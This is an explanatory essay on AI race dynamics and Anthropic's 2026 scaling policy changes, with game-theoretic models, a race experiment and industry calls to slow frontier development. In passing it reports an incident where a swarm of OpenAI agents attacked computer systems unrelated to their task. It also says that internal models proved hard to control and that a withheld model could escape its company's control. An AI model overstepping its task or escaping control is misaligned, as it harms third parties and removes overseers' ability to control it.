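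Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, attributes the change to a collective action problem, since the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

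Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons in a post about the new version. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies did not settle the matter, partly because stronger models were available by the time the studies finished. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to build. Williams and Freund add that a company that must pause on crossing a threshold has a reason not to admit crossing it.

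The new policy lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It separately makes recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. An appendix describes three situations in which rivals' behaviour would change what Anthropic does.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
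|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' protection, and to delay until it can |
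| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay anything |

Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. Now it starts with looser ones and will tighten them if rivals are careful or far behind. The difference matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because in that case the old policy kept the strict safeguards and the new one keeps the looser ones.

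Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps all three situations. In April, Anthropic had added that it might also pause in other circumstances, and described this change as mostly a clarification. It also changed its definition of "highly capable". In February, the term meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July, it meant either that AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because AI was doing the research, and seemed likely to accelerate further. The second test would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic could therefore rely heavily on AI to do its research before it had to delay anything.

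### When being in the lead would matter

Only the first situation could oblige Anthropic to hold back alone. How much delay this would cause depends on what counts as a significant lead, which the policy does not define. If it means six months, Anthropic would hold back only until its nearest rival was six months from having a similar model. Suppose also that Anthropic's safety work would take three years and the rival would hesitate for four months before releasing its model.

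| Time until the rival is able to release | Delay if Anthropic holds back regardless | Delay under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 22 months | 12 months |
| 8 months | 12 months | 2 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | None |

Anthropic gives up the last six months of delay before the rival is ready, and also the four months the rival hesitates before releasing, because the test is when a rival will develop such a model, not when it will release one. A rule like the new one would probably not have required Anthropic to withhold Claude in 2022, since Google and OpenAI already had comparable models.

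Leads have been short recently. By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI was about four months behind Mythos Preview in hacking. If the gap in automated research is similar, a six-month standard would require no delay, and a three-month standard would require about a month's delay. The promise would matter most to a company well over a year ahead that needed less than a year for its safety work. With an 18-month lead and ten months of safety work to do, Anthropic could finish the work and still be eight months ahead.

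The wording also makes it easier to stop delaying than to start. Anthropic needs clear evidence that no competitor is close before it has to delay, but it can stop as soon as it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Companies keep their strongest models secret, so that evidence will be hard to find. Someone who was 70% sure that every rival was a year behind would have good reason to wait, but the policy would probably not require it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the situations applies and will have to use its best judgment.

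A company that promises to hold back only if its competitors do needs strong evidence about all of them. If there are five competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is only 33%. If every company made the same promise, each could wait for the others to go first, and all of them would keep their promises whether they all held back or none did.

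### OpenAI's exception and who decides

In April 2025, OpenAI included a similar exception in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

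OpenAI's exception also applies later than the one in Anthropic's 2024 policy, which let Anthropic relax its safeguards when a rival was only about to pass a threshold. If OpenAI waits until a rival's dangerous system is public, relaxing its own rules cannot make such a system available any sooner, though a second one would give attackers another system to try.

Supporters of Anthropic's change say that if Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception when the time came, or dropped it openly and explained why. They thought the last option was the most honest. They had also never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

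They still see a drawback in making the promise depend on rivals. Breaking an unconditional public promise would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and actually pausing would have given governments a credible warning. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but announces a release anyway would have less effect. Eleven other companies have adopted policies like Anthropic's, and some may now weaken theirs. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its published reports.

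Anthropic has partly answered this last criticism. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has been able to request an outside review of its risk reports. The trust must also approve the reviewers. The chief executive and a safety officer normally decide whether a risk is acceptable, but if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too, version 3.0 also requires approval from the board and the trust. That rule covers the excuse critics worry about most, though the company's leaders still judge whether Anthropic is in the lead.

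The critics seem right that Anthropic could nearly always conclude that the conditions for a delay haven't been met. The supporters are right that a company with a four-month lead cannot achieve much by pausing for three years. But their argument doesn't rule out shorter pauses, because a company that is four months ahead can wait two months, whatever its rivals do, and still be in front.

### Racing when nobody can respond

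*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a simple model of the supporters' fear. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its level of safety. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival, and a disaster at 0.

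Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses complete safety, the follower can win by choosing a safety level just under 0.8. That is worth almost 0.8 to the follower, compared with 0.5 if it lets the leader win. To keep the follower from trying, the leader has to reduce its own safety to 0.4. The follower would then have to go down to 0.2 to win, and winning at that level is worth no more to it than letting the leader win. The chance of disaster is then 60%, even though both teams would lose everything in a disaster.

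In this example, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.5 would have allowed complete safety. This supports the idea that a company can be more cautious when it is further ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams can raise the danger, and that letting teams learn about each other's skills raises it too, because teams that know they are nearly level realize that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

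*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago with Mattias Polborn, also analyses how the desire to finish first can lead developers to sacrifice safety. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, point out that in both of these models each developer decides only once, so a developer that cuts safety never faces a rival's response.

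### Pacing when rivals can respond

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed speed below the firms' maximum. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. Once one does, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

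Let *a* be the rate at which a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profit, *b* the rate at which its rival's full-speed progress lowers it, and *v* the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. If both firms slow down to the speed of safety research, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *v*)(*a* − *b*). If a firm slows down alone, it gives up (1 − *v*)*a*, because its rival's progress still lowers its profit at the full rate. With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *v* = ½, a firm gives up 0.5 if both slow down and 1 if it slows down alone.

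The firms' choices depend on how the risk of disaster compares with these two costs. If the risk is below 0.5, racing is worth more than pacing even when both firms could slow down together, so no lasting slowdown is possible. If the risk is above 1, permanent racing is unstable, because a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

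In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where the risk is 0.9, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up and then races again earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. By their formulas, two evenly matched firms that pace together earn 16% more than two that race. The example illustrates Anthropic's collective action problem, although the leader loses little by briefly slowing down alone.

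The firms can stay at the slower speed without a contract. Each firm goes slowly as long as it sees its rival doing the same, and races permanently if it discovers that its rival has sped up. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races. A firm considering cheating therefore has to weigh a temporary advantage against a permanent race.

The size of that advantage depends on how long the firm can cheat before its rival finds out. Suppose companies release each model eight months after developing it, and outsiders can't see it before then. If safety research halves development speed, a firm that secretly skips it for those eight months gains a lead equal to four months of full-speed work. Its rival then starts racing too, but cannot close the gap. If the delay before discovery is long enough, the lead is worth more than continued cooperation, and pacing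 collapses.

Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can last. With the discount rate of 3 and constant risk used above, that lag is 0.61 units of time when the risk is 0.9, 0.20 when it is 0.7 and zero when it is 0.5. The units are arbitrary, but reducing the risk by less than a quarter, from 0.9 to 0.7, shortens the longest lag by two-thirds. When the risk is above 1, pacing can last with any lag.

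Transparency therefore helps here because firms can respond to what they learn, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it increases the danger. The newer model seems closer to the AI industry, where companies release several systems a year and watch each other closely. But it has only two firms, and both know how large the risk is. Real companies disagree about the risk, and one that puts it at 0.3 would race even if its rival put it at 0.9.

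### An experiment with a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The main analysis covers 338 people, recruited online, in 172 pairs. Each player ran a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, the game had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

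The player who was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, whereas players could earn at most 2.4 units in each round. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

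The experiment supported neither of the main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players were no more cautious when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their opponents. The odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one, and this held in every version of the analysis that tested it.

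The evidence about falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048), but the effect was smaller and not statistically significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimate was reversed, with those further ahead slightly more likely to make another.

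The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about how companies would treat a shared danger. It does suggest that people in a race tend to match their rivals. Conditional promises are meant to work this way, but people can match a rival's carelessness as easily as its caution.

### How long a leader can stop

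Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries and asks how long the leader could halt before the follower caught up. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. As it gets closer, there is less left to learn, so it slows down. If *u* is the ratio of progress from learning to progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops, and both research effort and the rate of learning stay constant, then

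catch-up time = lead × (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. This requires about four-fifths of the follower's initial progress to come from learning. Gan took the 12-month assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

This matters for the delay rule because *g*ᵢ, the time a rival needs, can be much longer than the lead if the rival has relied on the leader's ideas and the leader stops. Companies in the same country are probably more evenly matched than the two countries in this example. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind, but with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months. That figure seems the better guide for a company like OpenAI, which has its own large research programme.

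Mutual pauses get harder to maintain over time. Even if both sides stop training better models, they keep adding chips, so either could catch up faster if it cheated. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of a joint pause to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. A shorter catch-up time requires more frequent inspection, which eventually costs more than the pause is worth to the two sides. With Gan's numbers, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling that cost prevents a pause from starting. These numbers are illustrative, because Gan had no evidence to guide the choice of how much each country values being ahead.

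### The 2026 calls for a joint slowdown

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The statement asked for the means to slow down later, not for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. Signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Fortune (2026) reported. By mid-September the statement had 1,386 signatures.

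In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for an immediate slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

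If he was right about the acceleration, Anthropic may have been close to having a "highly capable" model under its own policy. But he described the same acceleration across the industry, so the company would have struggled to find clear evidence that no competitor was near. Its promise to delay while in the lead could then have lapsed just as the danger it was meant to address arrived.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, outside evaluators help because they shorten the time a company can cheat before rivals find out.

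OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support for slowing down. Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This is a large change from 2022, when Anthropic kept its reasons for withholding Claude mostly to itself. But statements of support commit a company to very little, and each company could truthfully say it was waiting for the others.

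### Antitrust law and industry self-regulation

American antitrust law may bar the companies from agreeing to slow down. It generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a pact to train or release models more slowly could count. A safety motive might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding kept the public safe from bad engineering. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

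There are good reasons for this law, since AI companies could use safety as an excuse to protect their profits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A company in that position has more to gain than its rivals from slowing everybody down.

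A conditional promise is legally safer than a pact, because a company that decides alone to match its rivals' caution has made no agreement with them. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also pace themselves without a contract, but they can see what their rivals are doing. Real companies may need to share secret information to be equally sure, which raises antitrust questions again. Congress could remove the problem by requiring every company to slow down.

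Amodei proposed such a law on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would make companies wait before using a new model to improve the next one, for 60 to 90 days according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Anthropic adopted a voluntary version in which it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Amodei said this wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026).

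Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer wholly inadequate. He assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic would need six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and six waits of the proposed legal length would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases because researchers could keep working with older models during the waits.

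These steps are small, but unlike the promises in the appendix, they do not depend on what rivals do. They also fit within the short leads companies now have. Investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it does not support the fear that any delay would be ruinous.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

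A week earlier, Mills (2026) had reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article citing more than two dozen sources, on a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, which were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved hard to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

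Anthropic also said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company can withhold a model from the public and still use it to write code and run experiments for the next one, which the company may then finish sooner. Outsiders could not misuse the withheld model unless they stole it, but it could still do harm inside the company or escape the company's control.

Secrecy could also make a joint slowdown harder to sustain. If companies stop releasing their best models, rivals lose the easiest way to see how fast they are moving. Anthropic's risk reports cover internal models only if the company judges that they pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. It publishes a report every three to six months, and since July the information in each report can be up to 30 days old at publication. A model that Anthropic began using the day after one report's cut-off date might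 therefore not appear in a report for about seven months. If safety research advanced at half speed, a company that raced secretly for that long would gain a lead of three and a half months of full-speed work.

Evaluators working inside the company could notice much sooner. For a joint slowdown, they would also need permission to tell its competitors what they had seen.
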